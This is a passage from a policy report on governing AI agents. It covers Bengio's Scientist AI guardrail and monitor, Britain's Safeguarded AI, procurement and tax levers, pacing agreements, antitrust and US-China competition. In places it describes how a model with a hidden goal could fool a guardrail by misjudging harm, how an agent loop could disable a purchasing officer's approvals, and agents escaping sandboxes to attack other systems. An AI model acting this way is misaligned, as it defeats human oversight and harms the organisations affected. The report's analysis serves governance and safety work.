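Ordinary software around the Predictor determines how its estimates are used. It includes a guardrail that blocks an output or action that would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the limit were a tenfold increase, the guardrail would block a switch to latex gloves that would raise the chance of a severe allergic reaction from 0.1 percent to 2 percent, because the odds would rise about twentyfold.

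A tenfold limit would still allow an action that raised the chance of harm from 10 percent to 50 percent, because the odds would rise only ninefold. Small increases also compound, so 100 actions that each raised the odds by 5 percent would together multiply them by about 130. Bengio and colleagues recognise this second problem and say that a developer would have to check the whole sequence of actions as well as each one.

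### How strong the safety argument is

A Predictor with a hidden goal could still defeat the guardrail by underestimating the harm from its own outputs. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce one. For a given kind of harm, their central result is

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

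They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge a message as safe 10,000 times to seriously harm 100 users. If each error had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm.

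The weak point in this example is the assumption that the errors are independent. If a single blind spot caused all 10,000 errors, the chance would be 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues offer the number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But they concede that nobody can directly calculate R or C in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large, but couldn't by themselves prove that it is small.

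The argument also leaves out misuse and honest mistakes caused by missing data. Everything else depends on labelled training data, and no finished method exists yet for labelling it. The result supports funding experiments but not regulatory approval of a product.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A common objection is that anyone could make the Predictor into an agent with a little extra software. The clinics' engineers could write a program that lists ten possible actions, uses the Predictor to find which is most likely to keep the shelves full for a year, carries it out, and repeats. The Predictor might give an honest estimate of a 90 percent chance that the shelves stay full, or 95 percent if the program disables the purchasing officer's approvals. The program would then disable them, unless a guardrail counted that as a harm.

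Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees "do not preclude" using the Predictor in an agent, and leave the safety of such agents to later work. The design would still have an advantage over current agents, because the goal would be in code that an engineer could read and change. In an agent trained by reinforcement learning, some of the goal may be hidden in the model. But someone with a copy of the Predictor could leave out the guardrail. A government that paid for the system could reduce this danger by offering it as an online service, with the guardrail attached, instead of letting people download it.

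Businesses would still earn more from agents than from tools, which is a strong objection to the hope that Scientist AI would replace agents. It is a much weaker objection to using the Predictor to supervise other companies' agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) describes this use, in which the system estimates whether an agent's next action is harmful and blocks it if the risk is too high. A business could buy the monitor along with its agent. The monitor would have to be fast and cheap enough to check every important action, and capable enough to predict what a powerful agent was about to do.

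### What LawZero has raised and shown

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit lab in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. The lab started with 15 employees and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months. Donations had passed $35 million by August, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). The chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026, according to LawZero (2026).

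Public money then replaced philanthropy as the main source of funding. LawZero reported that Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the laboratory on September 16, 2026. Canada pledged C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*. The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computers in Canada. Ministers from both countries stressed safety and technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. The emphasis on sovereignty may help the funding survive a change of government, but it could also push the laboratory towards building a national competitor.

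LawZero has not yet shown that the approach works at scale. Its July 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves the main experiments to future work. Its September announcement describes Scientist AI as still in development.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) chose to rely on mathematical proof. Its £59 million programme, described in *Safeguarded AI*, originally included a "gatekeeper" AI that would give quantitative safety guarantees for systems such as energy networks. ARIA planned to award £18 million to a nonprofit to develop the machine learning for it.

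In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that award. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway, and that the agency would probably have found no applicant worth funding. ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems too, partly because companies had made high-risk AI openly available, which it had expected they might not do.

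The programme, now led by Nora Ammann, is building open-source tools that let AI agents write software and prove that it meets a specification. A new round of cybersecurity funding opened in September 2026, and ARIA planned to notify applicants on November 30. Funded teams will build security software in eight-week stages, and a separate team will attack it.

A proof can establish more than an inspector's tests. It could show that the clinics' ordering tool rejects every order above $5,000, including orders nobody thought to test. But the proof covers only what the specification describes, so an agent could still place seven orders of $4,900 unless the specification also limited the total. The programme has moved from building an alternative kind of AI to making existing agents' outputs, and the systems around those agents, more reliable.

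This history shows that when a public AI research programme takes years to choose a team, companies may already have built what it was meant to fund. Governments get more for their money by funding work that companies have little reason to do, such as open tools for proving that safeguards work.

### The size of these budgets

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the *Financial Times* compiled after their first-quarter results. The commitments to LawZero and Safeguarded AI total roughly $300 million at recent exchange rates, about as much as the four companies planned to spend every three and a half hours. Other public schemes are smaller. A joint British-Canadian alignment project, which the Government of Canada (2025) announced, offers researchers grants of up to C$1.8 million.

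The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because capital spending pays for data centres that serve all kinds of customers, not just agent research. Companies can also copy research, so if LawZero found a better way to train monitors, OpenAI and Anthropic could use it without Canada paying for their computers. But if Scientist AI turned out to need as much computing as the best commercial models, C$300 million wouldn't keep it competitive for long, and a weak monitor might then have to judge a much stronger agent.

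### What a public buyer can require

Governments also buy AI, and a buyer can refuse a design without passing a law against it. If the clinics belonged to a public hospital system, their contract for a purchasing agent could include these terms:

- The agent has its own credential, which the clinics can revoke, and can use only the tools listed in the contract.
- The ordering tool enforces the spending limit in code.
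- The clinics hold a log of the agent's inputs and actions, which the agent can't change.
- Staff can halt the agent within a minute and get a list of its unfinished tasks. They test this before the first payment and every three months afterwards.
- The supplier reports any change to the model or its tools, and the clinics can withhold payment if a test fails.

US federal contracts already require some features of governable AI agents. Since 2016, a standard clause has required contractors that hold certain government information to limit access to authorised users and "processes acting on behalf of authorized users", and to identify both. An AI agent is such a process, so a contractor whose agent used a manager's login would find it hard to comply. The clause does not cover shutdown. White House guidance from April 2025 requires agencies using AI for high-impact decisions to provide human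 oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.

Public buyers in Europe can copy voluntary model clauses on record-keeping and human oversight into their contracts for high-risk AI systems. The clauses were published in 2025 with the European Commission's support.

Governments can also use purchasing rules for aims other than governability. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order shows how quickly a government can attach conditions to AI contracts, and a later president could remove conditions on governability just as quickly.

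### Whether the buyer is large enough

The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 2 percent of the world total. If it also accounted for 2 percent of the sales of a developer that sells $10 billion of agents a year, the developer would earn $200 million in revenue from it and, at a 40 percent margin, $80 million in profit. If the government required logs, credentials and stop controls that cost $50 million to build, the developer would build them to keep the contract.

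A developer that adds logs, credentials and compulsory approvals for federal buyers might not give them to other customers, because it could maintain a separate government version for, say, $20 million a year. It would put a log that other customers barely notice into every copy, since that is cheaper than maintaining two versions. But if compulsory approvals reduced other sales by 1 percent, the developer would lose about $39 million in profit, so it would include them only in the government version. On these assumptions, federal purchasing could spread logs and credentials through the market, but not approvals.

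In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard, which mainly required them to use less power when idle. The feature was cheap, and manufacturers soon built it into most computers. But later surveys of American offices found that most desktop computers weren't using it. To avoid the same problem, a contract for AI agents would have to require controls and also specify how the buyer sets them.

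Governments could have more influence over the design of AI agents if they bought them on the same terms. Public procurement amounts to roughly 13 percent of economic output in OECD countries, though most of it isn't spent on software. Common terms would also help small developers, which can't afford to build a different product for each agency.

### Taxing autonomy

No government appears to have adopted a tax on the autonomous operation of AI agents by early December 2026. The closest precedent, which concerned jobs, is South Korea's 2017 decision to reduce a tax break for investment in automation. Newspapers called it the world's first robot tax, although it didn't tax robots.

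A tax on autonomy would charge a business for each action its agent took without review. The medical supplier that uses an agent to chase debts prefers to review only 5 percent of its 10,000 accounts each month. Reviewing the other 9,500 would spare outsiders $21,000 in losses, or about $2.21 per account, but would cost the supplier $15,500 more overall. With a tax of $2.21 on each unreviewed account, the supplier would save money by reviewing them all.

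The tax works only if reviewers catch enough errors. If they caught 20 percent instead of 70 percent, the same tax would still make full review the supplier's cheapest option, even though full review would then cost society more than no review. A business could also avoid the tax by paying someone to click "approve" without checking anything. Taxing each wrong demand would avoid this, but someone would have to find the wrong demands, as with liability.

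A government would also have to decide what counts as one action, which is as difficult for a tax as for a limit on autonomous operation. A lower tax on actions that people can reverse would at least give developers a reason to add drafts and undo functions. A flat rate would not, because it would tax the clinics' narrow and broad agents the same.

### Purchase commitments and prizes

In a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one that meets a standard. Suppose it promised $4,000 for each of the first 100,000 licences that public bodies took for agents meeting a demanding standard of governability. A developer that put its chance of qualifying at 50 percent, and expected half of the sales if it did, could expect $100 million in revenue. It could justify spending up to that amount, less the cost of running the agents, on the research.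 If nobody qualified, the government would pay nothing.

The best-known advance market commitment began in 2009, when five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies supplied the vaccines, but the leading ones were already close to completion, so the commitment probably did more to expand production than to encourage research. No government appears to have made a similar commitment for governable AI agents.

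Prizes have come closer. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025 and offered millions of dollars for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. DARPA could judge the entries partly by planting flaws and counting how many each system fixed.

A prize for a secure spending limit could work similarly, with hackers trying to bypass each entry. A prize for a model with no hidden goals would be much harder to judge, because a model with hidden goals might behave well until the prize was awarded.

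## Agreements among companies and between countries

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A developer can win a prize or a public contract whatever its rivals do, but it gives up much less by pacing if they slow down too. In the two-firm race described earlier, a firm gained from restraint only when its rival could tell that the restraint was real.

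### What makes restraint last

For restraint to last, the parties need a shared limit precise enough that they can agree on whether someone has crossed it. They also need a way to verify that the others are keeping to it, and anyone who breaks it has to lose more than they gain.

A heavier penalty can partly make up for slow verification. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $200 million a month by secretly training a model past the agreed limit, and would pay a $1 billion penalty if caught. If inspectors always find out after three months, cheating earns $600 million, which is less than the penalty. If they take six months, cheating earns $1.2 billion and is profitable. It is also profitable at three months if inspectors catch only half the cheats, because the expected penalty is then $500 million. But no penalty helps if the limit is so vague that the developer can deny having crossed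 it.

None of the arrangements that companies and governments made or proposed in 2026 meets all three conditions.

| Arrangement | Shared limit | Verification | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing, proposed in 2023 | Failing a set of danger tests; pass mark left open | Whistleblowers, an auditor or a regulator | From bad publicity to fines, depending on the version |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | None | None; asks for tools to be developed | None |
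| White House accord, September 2026 | None on capability | Outside auditors, with no common method | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | A limit on capability, with no number yet | Published scores, but no named verifier | None |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | None announced | A channel for reporting incidents | None announced |

### An early plan for pausing together

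The oldest and most detailed of these plans is *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023). It proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or manipulating people. A developer whose model failed would stop training and deploying it and tell the other developers, who would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once someone had analysed the danger and the safeguards met an agreed standard.

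A developer that finds a danger and pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, so it has a reason not to look very hard for problems. If an agreement required its closest rivals to pause as well, it would lose much less ground and have less reason to avoid looking. However, a company with much weaker models might not have to pause, and could use the time to catch up.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In the other three, they sign an agreement, hire the same auditor, or obey a law. A shared auditor could tell the other developers when one company's model failed, so the companies wouldn't have to talk to each other directly.

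The plan does not specify how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as similar. These gaps would have mattered in 2026, when agents from four developers broke into other organisations' systems. Each company could have argued that its own model differed from the one that had just failed.

### The employees' statement and the White House accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

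The statement calls for the option to slow down, without committing anyone to do so, and acknowledges that the world lacks the tools. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. This is a modest benefit, because a company is more likely to open talks if it knows that senior people at its rivals want them too, and that those people know it wants them.

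On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises four layers of control:

- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
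- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) gives the wording of the accord. The accord's promises could make agents more governable, because the companies have to monitor models during training, when OpenAI missed several warnings. But the promises don't limit capabilities, so a company could double its pace of development and still comply.

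Verification is also weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to establish standards, but until those standards exist, one company's audit may be much easier to pass than another's. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That gives Accenture a strong reason not to offend Anthropic, though METR, which takes no payment, also examines the company.

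*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks it might still face some legal consequences, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. The FTC could easily make a case against a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor, but it would have more difficulty with one whose controls were merely poor, because the accord doesn't define "robust".

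### A limit on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI has proposed a limit on capability itself. On November 22, Pachocki suggested basing the limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score means better predictions.

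In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives token-prediction scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, a probability of about 50 percent, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they can monitor AI much better, for example with a successor to the programs that now read models' written reasoning.

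Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into a broader proposal on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the test for the first would focus on monitorability. Developers would then have a commercial reason to preserve legible reasoning, because they couldn't build a more capable model if people couldn't monitor the current one.

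Like other capability thresholds, a perplexity limit would go out of date more slowly than a limit on training compute. But scores are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well. One divides it into 250 tokens and scores 0.80, while the other divides it into 200 tokens and scores 1.00. The second looks less capable only because its tokens are longer. If scores were measured per character instead, both models would score 0.20.

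Choosing the text to test models on is harder. OpenAI used its own internal code, which other companies don't have, and their code may be written differently. A developer that wanted to stay under a limit would also have a reason to choose text that its model predicted badly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks different companies' scores can't be compared directly. An independent body could solve part of this problem by keeping a secret set of texts and testing every company's models on it.

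The more serious weakness for governing agents is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In those years, OpenAI went from selling a chatbot to selling agents, mostly by improving later training and teaching models to reason. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score could have allowed almost all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem, and OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests.

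The proposal does not yet specify a number, date, verifier or penalty. Altman calls it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. The 2026 proposal is for successive limits rather than a permanent stop, but someone would still have to check that every developer complied.

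### When cooperation becomes a cartel

Competitors that agree to slow down may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and simple agreements to restrict output, as illegal regardless of any benefit. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

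Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see a joint slowdown as a restriction on output. If it did, a safety justification would probably not save the agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's rule against members competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable.

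This suspicion is reasonable. Suppose four developers each spend $12 billion a year on training, mainly to avoid falling behind the others. If they all agree to cut that by a quarter, each saves $3 billion, and none loses customers to another. They could profit from this agreement even if it did nothing for safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, which would have spared them the cost of competing to make cleaner cars. They settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.

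Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk. A company can tell rivals about a new way agents escape from sandboxes without agreeing on when anyone will release a model. Mondaq describes a 2014 statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyberattack information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack, not prices, output or business plans.

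| What the companies do | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Report incidents and vulnerabilities to each other | Low |
| Develop a shared safety test | Low to moderate, depending on what else they exchange |
| Exchange dates for training or releasing models | High |
| Agree on a maximum capability or a pause | Highest |
| Ask Congress together for a limit on everyone | Low, because the law generally protects joint lobbying |

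Mondaq reports that several current and former officials opposed a special exemption for AI companies after Amodei's September essay. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect large companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work, and offered to meet with any company that had a concern. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

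Their answers deal well with the first two rows of the table but not with a joint limit. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver Amodei had requested, which would let developers discuss limits on the pace of development. Kanter is right that a company can secure its own sandbox without consulting anyone. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, and sharing technical information does not change that.

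The best argument for an exemption is that milder measures don't give companies enough protection. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, but its letter wouldn't bind a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, who can claim three times their damages. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees some joint research ventures the more lenient rule of reason, but it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the companies' separate research, as a pacing agreement would.

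Critics of an exemption don't trust the companies to use it well. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". *The American Conservative* expects pacing to favour established companies and argues that heavy regulation would crush new ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic, which proposed the slowdown, was winning the race at the time.

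If Congress granted an exemption, it could limit these dangers by requiring a government official to approve each agreement and attend the companies' meetings. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they work together under an agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. In 2020 the government used it to let suppliers of masks and other medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic. An AI exemption could also expire after two years, cover only training limits, and forbid discussion of prices or customers.

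A law that imposed the limit directly would be better than a voluntary agreement, because it would need no exemption and would bind developers that refused to join. Amodei made the second point himself in September, when he called regulation of all leading US developers the most effective method of pacing. Voluntary coordination is more useful as a way to work out the measurements before Congress writes them into law.

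### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

A limit on American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The argument is that if American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, China will eventually take the lead, and the most capable agents will come from companies that American law can't reach.

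A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk tests this argument. It estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work. Following includes distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), buying training materials after they become cheaper, reading about successful methods, and stealing secrets.

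The estimate combines two sources. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed US models by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that leading US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It calculated that distillation lets Chinese developers close about half of that gap.

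Halving a large advantage in computing power shortens the lead by much less than half, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the last. If American developers gave up half of their computing power, they would go from having 16 times as much as Chinese developers to eight times as much. Their lead before distillation would fall from 13 months to about 10, assuming it is proportional to the logarithm of that ratio.

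How quickly a slowdown would erase the American lead also depends on whether Chinese developers can keep up their speed without new American models to learn from. Suppose American developers work at half speed and Chinese developers start 6.5 months behind. If the Chinese developers continue at full speed, they catch up after 13 months. But part of their speed comes from following American models, and they can't follow one that hasn't been built yet. If their own research is 13 months behind and has to close the whole gap, they need 26 months.

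Developers working at half speed would take two years to make one year's progress, gaining only one of the extra years that Amodei wants for safety work. The United States would lose its lead under the first assumption and barely keep it under the second. A shorter slowdown is safer under both. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

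ChinaTalk also considers a law that would make developers delay releasing finished models for testing. If Chinese developers gain six months by following American companies, and American companies hold each model for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose about six months of models to learn from, so the balance between the countries might hardly change. But the delay wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities or restrict agents that a company uses only internally.

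Several assumptions in the analysis could be too optimistic. ChinaTalk acknowledges that there is little evidence on how much distillation helps, and the advantage in computing power could shrink if China made or smuggled in more chips. A common objection is that Chinese developers make better use of the chips they have. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more computing power can run more experiments, so they should discover most improvements first. This is plausible, but a developer doesn't need to discover most improvements to catch up with one that has slowed down.

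The average gap may also be misleading for agents. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers are closest to the American frontier in agentic coding. In February, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax, which focused on agentic coding, collected about 13 million of them. Coding agents can also speed up AI research, so a small American lead in this field could disappear faster than the average gap suggests.

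Other assumptions could make the analysis too pessimistic. Some American companies keep their best models private for months, and ChinaTalk would add about two months to the current lead to account for this. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data available for distillation by 90 to 99 percent. If those safeguards last, Chinese developers will have less to learn from even without a slowdown.

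The analysis is a good argument against the claim that any restraint would quickly give China the lead. It supports rules that would delay American developers by a few months, including most requirements for logs, credentials and monitoring, which don't limit training. It gives much less support to a pause of several years, for which the United States would need China's cooperation.

### Talks between governments

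China's cooperation will be hard to get. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to restrain China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. Those controls help preserve the American lead, but they also leave less to threaten China with if it breaks an agreement, because the United States already withholds many of the chips China wants.

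The US and Chinese governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his November essay.

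An incident channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose agents in an American hacking test escape and attack a Chinese hospital. Without a message from Washington, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. But the US government can report only what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face. The channel would work better if both countries required their developers to report such incidents quickly.

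Britain has tried to involve more countries. In November 2023 it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration set no limit on development. At a second summit, which Britain held with South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. This came close to a shared limit, but each company was to set its own thresholds, and the agreement had no inspectors or penalties.

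### Why a design rule is harder to verify abroad

Governments could more easily verify a limit on computing power than a rule about how to build agents, because large amounts of computing are hard to hide. Training a model with 10^26 operations over 90 days would take about 32,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would use about 45 megawatts, as much as roughly 37,000 American homes. Inspectors can look for the building, its power supply and its cooling equipment. Also, only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

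Violating a ban on long-term planning agents would leave no distinctive physical traces. Two developers could use the same chips and amount of electricity, one to train an agent that seeks reward over a single session and the other an agent that seeks it over a year. An inspector would need the training code and records to tell them apart. Governments would probably regard those as strategic secrets, and a developer could change the code after the inspection.

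Arms control offers precedents for agreements with and without inspections. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited bases and watched missiles being destroyed, and the two countries had eliminated 2,692 by 1991. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. A vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme for years after it joined.

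A limit on computing power has its own weaknesses. Inspectors who count chips can't easily tell whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. A treaty would also share the loopholes of a national compute threshold, such as retraining an existing model with little computing power, so it would have to require tests of finished models too. Inspectors could run the tests in the developer's building so that the model never left it, but they would have to make sure that the developer hadn't given them a weaker model.

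A government can enforce some design rules on foreign developers without inspecting them abroad. For example, it could forbid its banks, cloud providers and online shops from accepting orders from any agent without a credential that identifies a responsible company. A Chinese developer that wanted its agents to buy from American shops would then have to give them traceable identities, as an American developer would. The same approach could work for spending limits, which a payment service can enforce itself. It wouldn't work for rules about how developers train their models, because a bank can't check what goals an agent learned in training.

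## Who supports and who blocks legislation

Requiring American banks and online shops to refuse orders from unidentified agents would probably take an act of Congress. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on how developers build or release frontier models, although members of both parties had introduced several bills.

### What a bill needs

A bill first goes to a committee, and most bills never get any further. To become law, a bill has to pass the House by a simple majority and the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes. The president can then sign it or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

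Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Associated Press results reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need votes from four Republican senators to pass a bill that President Trump is willing to sign. To override a veto, they will need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

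These rules favour anyone who wants no law. Lawmakers sometimes get around them by adding a measure to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Opponents of state AI laws tried this in 2025 and failed. In November 2026, members of both parties were trying to do the same with limits on chip exports to China.

### How the Senate talks stalled

A proposal can stall even when it has support from both parties. On September 10, 2026, senators were close to agreeing on an AI safety bill and might introduce it the following week, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly about their companies' products (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Six days later, the chance to act before the elections was almost gone (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). By the end of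 the month, the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, already had a bill, S. 2938, to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In mid-September they asked congressional leaders for a vote on it, arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough. But Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before a six-week recess. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Party leaders largely control which bills get a vote, so they can block a bill by not scheduling one.

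Similar bills had failed before. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, invited technology executives to nine closed meetings on AI. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and personal data later failed despite support from both parties. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) blame the failures partly on the secrecy, while Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since the 2026 talks stalled amid intense public attention.

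### Where the main groups stand

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures, such as the White House accord. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing and rejects what the order calls overly burdensome regulation, but includes some national security measures.

The administration has also opposed binding rules from its own party. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House told the state senate's leader in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

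But the administration intervenes when it sees a danger. In June, it restricted two of Anthropic's models through export controls and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Members of both parties questioned the legal basis for the export controls. Developers therefore have no fixed federal rules for releasing a model, yet the government may suddenly order them to withdraw one. Even a company that dislikes regulation might reasonably prefer a statute with known conditions and a right of appeal.

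Anthropic asks for binding federal rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-wrote the company's November proposal for limits on capability, but earlier in the year he gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political funding network that favours light regulation. He dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate on September 16 (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They didn't say whether the standards should cover how developers build their systems.

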